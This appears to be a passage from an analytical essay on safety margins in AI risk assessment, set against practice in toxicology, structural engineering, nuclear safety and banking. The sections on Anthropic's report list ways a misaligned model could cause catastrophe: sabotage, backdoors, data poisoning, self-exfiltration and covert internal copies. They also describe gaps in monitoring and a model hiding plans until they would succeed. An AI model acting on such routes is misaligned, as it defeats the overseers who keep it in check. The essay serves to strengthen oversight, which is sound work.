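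Assuming that a system is certain to fail if its safety argument is unsound is far too harsh for most systems, as the Brookhaven case suggests. If an unsound argument would mean only a 10% chance of failure, the estimated risk falls from 1% to about 0.1%, and if it would mean a 1% chance, to about 0.01%. But the estimate is then only as good as the assessor's figure for a situation in which, by assumption, the assessor has misunderstood the system. A company that uses 10% therefore has to argue for it separately, on grounds that would still hold if the main argument were unsound. It might argue, for example, that even a dangerous model could do little harm because only 50 vetted people can use it.

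Ord and colleagues start from an acceptable level of harm and calculate how low the risk would have to be if the safety argument were unsound. For the Large Hadron Collider, they suppose a limit of 1,000 expected deaths and only a 1 in 10,000 chance that the argument is unsound. Since the disaster would kill 6.5 billion people, the risk given an unsound argument would have to be below 0.15%. They consider it "overly bold" to assume this without a substantive argument. An AI company can do the same calculation more easily than it can estimate the risk given an unsound argument. If it accepts a risk of 1 in 10,000 and sees a 1% chance that its safety case is wrong, it needs a reason to believe that the risk would stay below 1% even if the case were wrong.

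### How evidence can lower the bound

The worst-case bound assumes that nobody has seen the system work. A system that is certain to fail can't pass a realistic trial, so a single success rules out the worst case. Conservative Bayesian inference extends this reasoning. The expert states only what they are prepared to defend, such as 99% confidence in a claim, and the method finds the most pessimistic set of beliefs consistent with both that statement and the trial results.

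After *n* successes in a row, the most worrying remaining possibility is a failure probability of roughly 1/(*n* + 1). A much higher one would probably have caused a failure by now, and a much lower one would do less harm. For large *n*, the bound is approximately

*y* + *x*/(2.7*n*)

where 2.7 is the constant *e*. The table applies the exact method to a claim of one in a million with 1% doubt.

| Successful trials | Worst-case probability of failure next time |
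|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 1 | 0.25% |
| 10 | 0.035% |
| 100 | 0.0038% |
| 1,000 | 0.00047% |

The result depends heavily on the expert's prior confidence. With no prior confidence, 1,000 trials without a failure support only a limit of about 0.3%, by the confidence-limit calculation described earlier. If the expert starts out 99% confident, the same trials bring the worst case down to about 5 in a million.

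However, trials can reduce a doubt only if they could have confirmed it. Suppose, for illustration, that 0.2 percentage points of the 1% doubt come from the possibility that a model behaves well in tests but fails in real use. Such a model would pass every trial, so the bound can't fall below about 0.2%, however many trials the company runs. Besides test awareness, Anthropic's August report lists another limitation of this kind, which is that models' abilities and tendencies may change suddenly with scale. Mowshowitz gives a reason to expect such a change. A model capable enough to see that a harmful plan would probably fail won't attempt it, and may begin only when it judges that the plan would work, so its clean record until then would be little evidence of safety.

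Ord and colleagues recommend using independent arguments to address doubts that tests can't resolve. Their example is the analysis of black-hole risk at the Large Hadron Collider, which makes three arguments. First, any black holes would evaporate. Second, even if they didn't, they would be unable to shed their electric charge quickly. They would have to do so for the collider's black holes to be dangerous while those made by natural cosmic rays were harmless. Third, even if both of those arguments were wrong, black holes that could consume the Earth quickly would already have destroyed dense stars. If each argument had a 1% chance of being wrong and the errors were independent, the chance of all three failing would be one in a million. In practice the errors aren't fully independent, because all three arguments use some of the same physics.

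### When a pathway is missing

For AI, the most important source of model uncertainty is an incomplete list of dangers. Suppose a company estimates that all the routes to catastrophe it knows of carry a combined risk of 0.1%, but a route it hasn't thought of adds another 2%. If the company applies a tenfold margin to its estimate, it will report a risk of 1%, when the total is 2.1%.

A margin of 21 would have been enough, but the company could not have known that without knowing about the missing route. Multiplying by a margin also works less well as the company gets safer. In the next table, the company improves its safeguards against the known routes while the risk from the missing route stays the same.

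| Modelled risk | Reported with a tenfold margin | True total | Margin needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 5% | 2.5% | 5 |
| 0.1% | 1% | 2.1% | 21 |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 2.01% | 201 |

The reported figure falls fiftyfold while the true risk falls by only a fifth. The allowance for unknown risks shrinks along with the modelled risk, although the company has learned nothing about them. A fixed allowance, added to the estimate instead of multiplied into it, wouldn't shrink this way. It might still be the wrong size, but people could see it and argue about it.

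### Do Anthropic's eight pathways suffice?

Anthropic's August 2026 argument about misaligned models depends on a list like this. It considers eight ways in which a misaligned model could contribute to a catastrophe:

- doing subtly worse work across a wide range of safety research
- sabotaging particular pieces of safety research
- planting backdoors in code to help future misaligned models
- poisoning the data used to train future models
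- copying itself out of the company and operating on its own
- running a lasting, unauthorised copy of itself inside the company
- undermining research at other large AI developers
- undermining decisions in major governments.

Anthropic's accounting has a separate term for harm through any pathway other than the eight, and correctly adds it to the harm through those eight. But the company gives no number for this term and relies instead on Claim 7, that "threat modeling is sufficient". It argues that it has thought carefully about how misalignment could lead to catastrophe and that these eight are the routes it could find. For each one, it argues either that the route is unlikely or that it would notice and intervene in time.

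Mowshowitz thinks the list of eight pathways is reasonable but rejects the claim. Developers test a model on "held-out" examples, which they keep out of its training, to find out whether it works on cases it hasn't seen. He argues that the eight pathways could serve as a similar test for unexpected dangers only if Anthropic had built its defences without considering them. Anthropic built the defences with all eight in mind, so their success against those pathways is weak evidence that they would work against a ninth.

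Even a proper held-out test would leave a lot of doubt if it covered only eight pathways. Suppose Anthropic had designed its safeguards first, someone else had then drawn eight pathways at random from all the possible ones, and the safeguards had stopped every one. The 95% upper limit on the share of pathways that the safeguards miss would still be 1 − 0.05^(1/8), or 31%.

Mowshowitz also says that Anthropic's list of eight pathways leaves out incidental harm. The threat model covers harm that a model intends, not sloppy code or honest mistakes. He argues that the events at OpenAI that led up to the hacking of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, mostly involved incidental harm. A model pursuing its own ends had corrupted part of the training process without aiming to sabotage it. If he is right, a company could guard against all eight pathways and still suffer the damage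 that the list is meant to prevent. Anthropic could answer that incidental harm has not been catastrophic so far, but neither has harm through the eight pathways.

Anthropic's better defence is that its safeguards cover more than the eight pathways it lists. Its monitors also look for deception, deliberate sabotage, weakened security and attempts to escape observation, and a model following an unlisted pathway would probably have to do at least one of these. Mowshowitz accepts that this would help a great deal if models couldn't act covertly, as Claim 1 states. But if Claim 1 is wrong, the defences against both listed and unlisted pathways would be weaker.

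The monitoring also has gaps where Anthropic expects no danger. It skips any step in which a model doesn't use a tool, on the assumption that such a step can't do harm, so a model could plan or try to persuade a user there without being monitored. Outside the channels it watches closely, Anthropic samples about 0.02% of all traffic. An unforeseen behaviour would have to occur about 15,000 times to have a 95% chance of appearing in that sample at least once, and the monitor would then have to recognise it. Mowshowitz suggests that monitors should also flag anything they can't explain, which seems an easy way to look for pathways that nobody has listed.

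### Searching for what is missing

An assessor can get some evidence about how complete a list is by asking someone else to add to it. According to Mowshowitz, a METR staff member who attacked Anthropic's monitoring found several new weaknesses, none as severe as those the company already knew about. This is mild evidence that the company had already found the worst weaknesses, but it also shows that its list was incomplete enough for one outsider to extend.

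Something similar happened with the cybersecurity incidents behind the raised misalignment rating. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the search that found the first three incidents missed a set of transcripts in which the model also had internet access. Staff came across these transcripts in August while gathering material for METR, and found a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. This search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

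Ecologists use pairs of searches like these to estimate how many animals they haven't seen. If the first search finds 3, the second finds 4 and all 3 are among the 4, the standard estimate of the total is 3 × 4/3, or 4, which suggests that none were missed. The estimate assumes that the searches are independent, but here both relied partly on AI to find suspicious transcripts, and staff designed the second after they knew about all four incidents. The second search is still much better evidence than the first with a margin added. Doubling the first count to six would have allowed for the fourth incident, but nobody would have known to notify the organisation whose system the model had entered.

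Outside review is another kind of second search, and its value depends on what the reviewers can see. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their review for METR, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, as "relatively lightweight" and based solely on the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part, though it made no redactions. With only the report, reviewers can find faults in the reasoning or think of a missing pathway, but they can't find a pathway that would show up only in the company's logs. METR expects different terms for later reviews.

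### Should a company put a number on the unknown?

Collman, Rogero and Brewer argue in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* that companies identify risks when they should be estimating the total risk. They wrote for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that expects superintelligent AI to end in disaster unless understanding improves greatly, and they reviewed five company frameworks published between 2023 and early 2025. They found that the frameworks supported only the claim "we have addressed all the pathways we know of", which is much weaker than "we have addressed all the important pathways".

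One of Collman and colleagues' examples is Anthropic's March 2025 policy, in which the company promised a compelling case that no threat model it had left unevaluated posed a substantial risk. The same policy left out highly persuasive AI because Anthropic didn't yet understand it well enough. Collman and colleagues point out that a company could justify leaving out a danger by showing that its risk is below some figure, but a lack of understanding is no reason to think the risk is small.

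They add that if something is searching for the gap, defending 99% of the possible routes may stop only 1% of attacks. The dispute over the eight pathways is sharpest on this point. A list that covers most of the probability removes most of the risk if catastrophes come from accidents, which don't look for weak points. But a capable model looking for a way around its safeguards will use whichever route the list omits. Anthropic's threat model is about intentional harm, so its list has to meet the harder standard.

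Collman and colleagues accept that a company's figure for the risk from unknown pathways may be a guess, and want companies to publish it so that others can criticise it. They compare this with NASA, which publishes estimates of the chance of catastrophic failure. They also describe how petroleum companies separate incidents whose cause was on the register of known risks from those whose cause was not. An AI company could base its guess on a similar record. If, hypothetically, 3 of its last 10 serious incidents had causes that its threat models didn't include, the company would struggle to defend a claim that unlisted pathways contribute almost nothing to the risk. But it couldn't derive the figure from this record alone, because less severe incidents may have different causes from catastrophes.

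### Confidence in AI safety cases

To account for model doubt in a safety case, a company has to state how confident it is in the case as a whole. Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, tried to do this for an argument about cyber misuse. They used Assurance 2.0, a method in which assessors estimate their confidence in each basic claim and search for "defeaters", reasons the claim might be false. To make the estimates easier to reproduce, they had several language models give a probability, see one another's reasoning and revise, as human experts do in the Delphi method. They concluded that confidence was difficult to quantify but that the attempt improved the safety case, and they proposed a way to decide which defeaters to investigate first.

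As an illustration, suppose a case needs eight claims to hold and assessors are 95% confident in each. If the claims are independent, confidence in the whole case is 0.95⁸, or 66%. If the same circumstances would make all eight false, it is 95%, and if no two of them can be false together, it is 60%. The worst-case bound would therefore be between 5% and 40%, which would stop almost any release. A company would learn more by working out how much harm would follow if each claim failed than by trying to raise its confidence in each from 95% to 96%. The language-model panel has a related weakness, because models trained on similar data may miss the same defeater.

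Researchers from the older field of safety assurance think the problem starts earlier. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) object that AI safety cases tend to argue that a system is safe because its developer tested it before release and found no problems. They write that an aircraft engine is safe to use because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, with tests as one part of the argument. Engineers in industries such as aviation begin by identifying hazards and keep the safety case up to date until they retire the system. Without that work, a safety case can become "paper safety", a document that confirms what the company had already decided. The paper also identifies a published safety case template for cyberattack risk that places evidence directly beneath the claim that a system poses no risk of novel attacks, with no argument to connect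 them.

The criticism only partly applies to Anthropic's August report. One of the report's supporting claims concerns the specific processes used to train the models, and Mowshowitz describes how the company had Claude Mythos check its training tasks for any that reward seeking power. Feakins and colleagues want this sort of evidence from development. Mowshowitz notes that the check assumes each task works as it appears to. If a task is impossible to complete honestly, a model may learn from it to cheat, and someone reading the task's description wouldn't notice.

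Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, doubt that the older methods are enough on their own to find the missing pathways. Traditional safety cases rely on a precise specification and a complete analysis of hazards, whereas developers discover what an AI model can do only after they have trained it. They propose a safety case that changes as tests and monitoring reveal new abilities and failures. Feakins and colleagues also want a case that lasts for the life of the system, so the two papers partly agree. Hazard analysis during development could well have caught the contractor filter gap, because someone at the company chose the setting that caused it. It is much less likely to identify a danger that depends on an ability no model has yet shown. To handle such a danger, a company needs a rule for incidents that fit none of the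 safety case's pathways, such as suspending the overall rating until staff have checked which claims the incident affects.

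## How other industries size, record and retire their margins

Toxicologists, structural engineers, nuclear regulators and bank supervisors all started with rule-of-thumb margins. Over several decades, each found ways to test its margins, split them into parts or remove them. Their progress depended on the data they had.

### Toxicology's factor of 100

To set a safe daily intake for a chemical, toxicologists usually take the highest dose that caused no observed harm in laboratory animals and divide it by 100. The 100 combines a factor of 10 for differences between animals and humans with another factor of 10 for differences between people.

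In 1994 a meeting of the International Programme on Chemical Safety (IPCS), a programme run by several UN agencies, discussed how to split each factor into two parts, one for how much of the chemical reaches the organ it damages and one for how strongly the organ reacts.

| Difference | Amount reaching the organ | Reaction of the organ | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals to humans | 4.0 | 2.5 | 10 |
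| Person to person | 3.16 | 3.16 | 10 |

According to IPCS's *Chemical-Specific Adjustment Factors*, the animal-to-human split was based largely on physiological differences between rodents and people. The person-to-person split was based on drug research, including measurements of how much of a drug ended up in different people's blood. Toxicologists could therefore size all four parts without data on the chemical they were assessing. When they have such data, they use it to replace the part it concerns and keep the other three.

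Suppose the harmless dose in rats is 50 mg per kilogram of body weight, so the default limit for people is 0.5 mg per kilogram. A study then finds that the same dose delivers 1.6 times as much of the chemical to the human organ as to the rat's. This 1.6 replaces the default 4.0, so the total factor falls to 1.6 × 2.5 × 3.16 × 3.16, or 40, and the limit rises to 1.25 mg. If the study had found a ratio of 8, the total would have risen to 200 and the limit would have fallen to 0.25 mg, so a manufacturer that pays for such a study can't be sure of getting a looser limit.

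Data on differences between people give a range rather than a single number, so someone has to decide how much of the population to protect. IPCS calls this a policy decision and suggests giving decision-makers figures for percentiles such as the 90th, 95th or 97.5th.

Splitting the factors also makes disagreements easier to locate. According to *Current practice and recommendations for advancing how human variability and susceptibility*, the EPA uses a default factor of 10 for differences between people, while California uses 30. The whole gap comes from the first part of the factor, which California sets at 10 instead of about 3 to allow for children and genetic differences.

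An important weakness of the method is that suitable data are rare. The old factor of 100 still applies to most chemicals, and IPCS doesn't claim that 100 is the ideal number.

### Partial factors in structural engineering

Older building codes often used one overall safety factor, while many modern codes use partial factors that each cover one source of uncertainty. Under the Eurocodes, the European design standards, an engineer typically multiplies the weight of the structure by 1.35 and the load from people or wind by 1.5, then divides the strength of the reinforcing steel by 1.15.

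The Eurocodes relate these factors to a target probability of failure. For an ordinary building over 50 years, the target "reliability index" is 3.8, which means the expected gap between strength and load is 3.8 times the standard deviation of that gap. If the gap follows a bell curve, the probability of failure is about 1 in 14,000.

The Eurocodes then apply 80% of the 3.8 to strength and 70% to load. If engineers instead applied the full 3.8 to both, and both were equally uncertain, the failure probability would be about 1 in 25 million. The same compounding made the US estimates for hazardous waste sites so high.

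An engineer normally starts from a strength that 95% of samples exceed, which is already 1.645 standard deviations below the middle. The partial factor has to cover the rest. If strength is lognormal and its standard deviation is a fraction *V* of its mean, the factor is approximately

e^((0.8 × 3.8 − 1.645) × *V*)

This simplified formula gives the following factors for three illustrative levels of variation and three targets.

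| Variation in strength (*V*) | Target 1 in 2,100 | Target 1 in 14,000 | Target 1 in 120,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.05 | 1.07 | 1.09 |
| 10% | 1.10 | 1.15 | 1.20 |
| 20% | 1.22 | 1.32 | 1.43 |

A steelmaker that halves the variation in its product can justify a smaller safety factor, and a government that wants safer hospitals can choose a stricter target. Both can calculate how much the factor should change.

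Such calculations rely mostly on strength tests, weather records and load surveys, not data from collapsed buildings. Part of the margin comes from tradition, because committees set many of the factors to make new designs about as reliable as older buildings that had stood up well. The factors don't cover gross human error, which causes many collapses. The 1 in 14,000 figure is useful for comparing designs, but not for predicting how many buildings will collapse.

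### Nuclear safety's move to best estimates

US nuclear rules from the 1970s prescribed pessimistic models for an accident in which a reactor loses its cooling water. The calculated temperature of the metal tubes around the fuel had to stay below 2,200°F (about 1,200°C), and no more than 17% of the metal could oxidise.

The IAEA, the international body for nuclear energy, explains that early analysts used pessimistic assumptions throughout to make up for what they didn't know. Experiments then filled many of those gaps. The US nuclear regulator, the NRC, found that in some areas the required models were more conservative than the remaining uncertainty in the data justified.

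To allow realistic models, the NRC considered either lowering the 2,200°F limit to leave room for error or keeping the limit and requiring plants to calculate the uncertainty in their results. ACRS (1988), the regulator's advisory committee on reactor safety, reviewed a final proposal that took the second approach, and the change became law that September in NRC's *Emergency Core Cooling Systems; Revisions to Acceptance Criteria* (1988). Because the limit stayed fixed, the allowance for error in the calculation appeared in only one place.

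Pessimistic inputs, it had also turned out, could produce optimistic results. The IAEA's 2009 guide gives the example of a small leak in the cooling system. The seemingly cautious assumption that the reactor is running at high power can raise the calculated level of the steam-and-water mixture around the fuel. The mixture cools the fuel, so the calculated peak temperature may be too low. Assuming that steam carries less water along with it raises the calculated temperature of the upper core, but also makes the reactor refill with water too soon in the calculation.

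The current guide therefore discourages calculations that are pessimistic throughout, except where scientific knowledge and experimental support are limited. One alternative is a "best estimate plus uncertainty" calculation. Analysts vary the uncertain inputs at random, run the model many times and typically have to show with 95% confidence that at least 95% of possible results meet the limit. By the earlier calculation for trials without a failure, 59 runs are enough if all of them meet the limit, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. The runs don't reveal errors in the model itself, so analysts also have to check it against experiments.

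*Appropriate Conservatism in Safety Cases* (2015), from the British nuclear operators' Safety Directors Forum, describes what happens without such checks. One operator routinely calculated both a worst-case radiation dose and a best estimate. For internal doses, the two differed by a factor of about 200. A review found that the "best estimate" already contained many cautious assumptions and was conservative enough by itself.

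In another of the guide's examples, safety staff asked specialists whether stored radioactive packages could overheat and leak if the ventilation failed. Four weeks later, the specialists replied that they couldn't prove a leak was impossible. The staff assumed there would be a leak, and after several more weeks concluded that the store needed another fan with its own backup generator. They learned only afterwards that the specialists had ignored heat loss by conduction and assumed that the temperature would keep rising. A fuller analysis showed that no leak could reasonably occur.

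This resembles the AI companies' "we can't rule it out", and the guide's advice is similar to the break-even rule for safeguards. If assuming a leak had required no changes to the building, the staff could have kept the assumption, as long as they labelled it conservative. Because the assumption required a new fan and generator, they should have gone back to the specialists sooner.

### Corrections and margins in banking

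Banks use models to estimate how much they could lose, and supervisors have long worried that banks will pad a poor model's estimates instead of improving the model. The Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), known as SR 11-7, was the main US guidance on this for 15 years. The version from the US deposit insurer, FDIC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2024), says "informed conservatism" can be a tool but is "not an excuse to avoid improving models". It adds that conservatism can become an "impediment" to developing a model properly if it discourages the bank from trying.

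The guidance also asks banks to define and measure any conservatism they claim. Choosing an extreme point on a distribution isn't cautious if the distribution is wrong. If staff often override a model, or their overrides consistently improve its results, the model probably needs revising.

In April 2026 US supervisors replaced SR 11-7 with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). Its sections on developing, using and validating models don't repeat SR 11-7's warning about conservatism. The new guidance isn't enforceable, although supervisors can still act against unsafe practices.

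The European Banking Authority sets more detailed rules in its *Guidelines on PD estimation, LGD estimation and the treatment of defaulted exposures*, which require banks to separate the correction of a known bias from the margin they add for uncertainty. The correction can raise or lower the risk estimate, and the result is the best estimate. The bank then adds the margin, which may never lower the estimate. The margin has three parts: A for faulty data or methods, B for changes such as looser lending standards, and C for general estimation error.

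This illustrative table shows how a bank might estimate the share of borrowers who will default in a year.

| Step | Change (percentage points) | Default rate |
|---|---|---|
| Rate in the bank's records | | 2.0% |
| Correction for defaults missing from the records | +0.2 | 2.2% (best estimate) |
| Margin A, because the number missing is uncertain | +0.3 | 2.5% |
| Margin B, because lending standards have loosened | +0.2 | 2.7% |
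| Margin C, for estimation error | +0.2 | 2.9% |

The bank has to list every deficiency, record how it calculated the margins and make a plan to fix the causes. If its rebuilt records confirm the 2.2%, it can remove margin A and use 2.6%. Margin C can shrink as data accumulate but must stay above zero.

Adding the three margins in full is itself cautious. If the errors are independent and each margin represents the same number of standard deviations, the combined margin should be the square root of 0.3² + 0.2² + 0.2², or about 0.4 points instead of 0.7. In a discussion paper, the EBA (2026) acknowledges that calculating margins A and B sometimes takes more work than the risk justifies, and that separating their components can lead to double counting. It is considering a simpler optional method for A and B. It is also considering a more standard method for C, because current methods can give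 "overly conservative results" where few borrowers have defaulted.

### Five questions for an AI adjustment

These practices suggest five questions to ask about any conservative adjustment:

1. Which error does it cover? Toxicologists can replace the 4.0 with data because they know which biological difference it represents.
2. How did someone set its size? A structural engineer can calculate a partial factor from the variation in strength and a target.
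3. Where does it enter? The NRC put the allowance in the calculation and left the limit alone.
4. Does it change the decision? In the store with the radioactive packages, one untested assumption led to plans for a fan and a generator.
5. What would remove it? European banks have to plan how to fix the faults behind margins A and B.

The table puts these questions to four adjustments that Anthropic has made.

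| | Buffer: sixfold in effective compute (2023) | Multiplier: treating an uplift of 2.53 as too close to the bound of 2.8 (2025) | Haircut: leaning below a speed-up estimate of just under 2 (August 2026) | Raised rating: "very low" to "low" (August 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error covered | Progress between tests | Probably noise from small groups | Possible overstatement of the speed-up | Doubts after incidents in cybersecurity tests |
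| How the size was set | Larger than the fourfold testing interval, but the test score was a judgement | No rule given | Size not stated | One step, with no defined size |
| Where it enters | The test score that triggers action | The comparison with the bound | The reading of the central estimate | The overall rating, after the argument |
| Changes the decision? | It could, by pausing training | Yes, in part, since other tests also raised concern | Not alone, since the estimate was already below 2 | No visible change |
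| What would remove it | Evidence that the buffer was larger than sixfold | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

The buffer does best because it was partly derived and staff have a way to show that it was too large. The raised rating does well on the third question because Anthropic published both the rating its arguments supported and the one it chose.

The haircut to the speed-up makes the risk look smaller, so under the EBA's rules a European bank couldn't count such a haircut as a margin. The bank could make the reduction only as a correction, with evidence that the corrected figure was more accurate. Anthropic may have such evidence, but readers of the public report can't check it.

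Under the British nuclear guide, an assessor whose cautious calculation gives a dose of 19 against a threshold of 20 shouldn't raise the 19 to 20 just because it is close. This advice doesn't apply to Anthropic's decision about the multiplier, because it assumes that the 19 already includes considerable, demonstrable conservatism. Anthropic's 2.53 was the ratio of two average scores from groups of about ten people, and the stated margins were consistent with a ratio as high as 5.3. Anthropic could have justified the same safeguards with a general rule that the upper end of the range, not the average, must be below 2.8.

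That rule would also have answered the fifth question, because a larger trial narrows the range. If the assisted group's score stayed at 63%, the control group's margin would have to shrink from 13 points to 2.5 to bring the whole range below 2.8. If the margin shrinks with the square root of the group's size, each group would need about 27 times as many people, or roughly 250. Applying existing safeguards may well be cheaper than running such a trial, but if the company does that instead, it should expect the adjustment to last.

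Under the old US banking guidance, Anthropic's routine use of precautionary classifications for known biological and chemical weapons would suggest that the tests need replacing.

### How far the comparison goes

Like AI companies, some of these industries have almost no catastrophes from which to calibrate a margin. Structural engineers test the parts of a building and use well-established mechanics to work out how the whole structure will behave. To confirm a failure probability of 1 in 14,000 from collapses alone, they would need about 42,000 similar buildings to stand for 50 years without one failing.

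AI assessors can test some parts too, such as how often a filter fails or how many novices complete a laboratory step, but they have no equivalent of structural mechanics for combining the results. The same results for the five stages of the earlier illustrative attack could mean an overall uplift of 1.3 or 3.7, depending on whether the same people succeeded at every stage. Steel tests leave less doubt about a beam. An attacker or a misaligned model might also look for the weakest part of the design, a problem that steel doesn't pose.

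The speed of change in AI is a harder problem. Toxicologists had used the factor of 100 for decades before they split it, the US nuclear rule took about 14 years to change, and the EBA is reviewing its margins after almost ten. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy in under five months of 2026. If a factor took even two years to calibrate, it would fit models that few people still used. The new US banking guidance excludes generative and agentic AI because these systems are "novel and rapidly evolving". That exclusion concerns AI that banks use, not safety assessments of AI, but the difficulty is similar.

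A company can partly avoid this by calibrating its testing process, which changes more slowly than its models. Suppose the record of ten past models described earlier shows lognormal elicitation gaps with a median of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5 in their logarithms. Following the EBA's approach, the company would first correct the next result by a factor of 2, then multiply by a margin for the spread. With only ten models, the 95% prediction limit is about 2.6 times the median, so the margin is about 2.6 and the total allowance about 5.2. With hundreds of models, the margin would fall to about 2.3 and the total to about 4.6.

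If the company has changed its training method, it also needs something like the EBA's margin B, and it can't work out the size of that margin from its old data. It could at least record the extra margin separately and replace it once outside users have had the new model for a few months.

Where even this isn't possible, the IAEA's exception for poorly understood systems supports using pessimistic assumptions throughout, as in the early days of nuclear power. The assessor would still have to vary the inputs to check that each pessimistic choice raises the estimated risk. The British guide warns that assessors are more likely to be too optimistic about new technology, because it can fail in unusual ways or become much more dangerous after a small change.

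The other industries also have outside oversight. Expert bodies set the default factors for food chemicals, standards committees set the partial factors for buildings, and supervisors must approve European banks' models. An AI company usually chooses its own margin, collects the evidence about it and decides when to drop it. Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice must at least describe their safety margins to the AI Office. If they also had to state in advance what evidence would justify removing each margin, officials could check for that evidence when a company dropped one.
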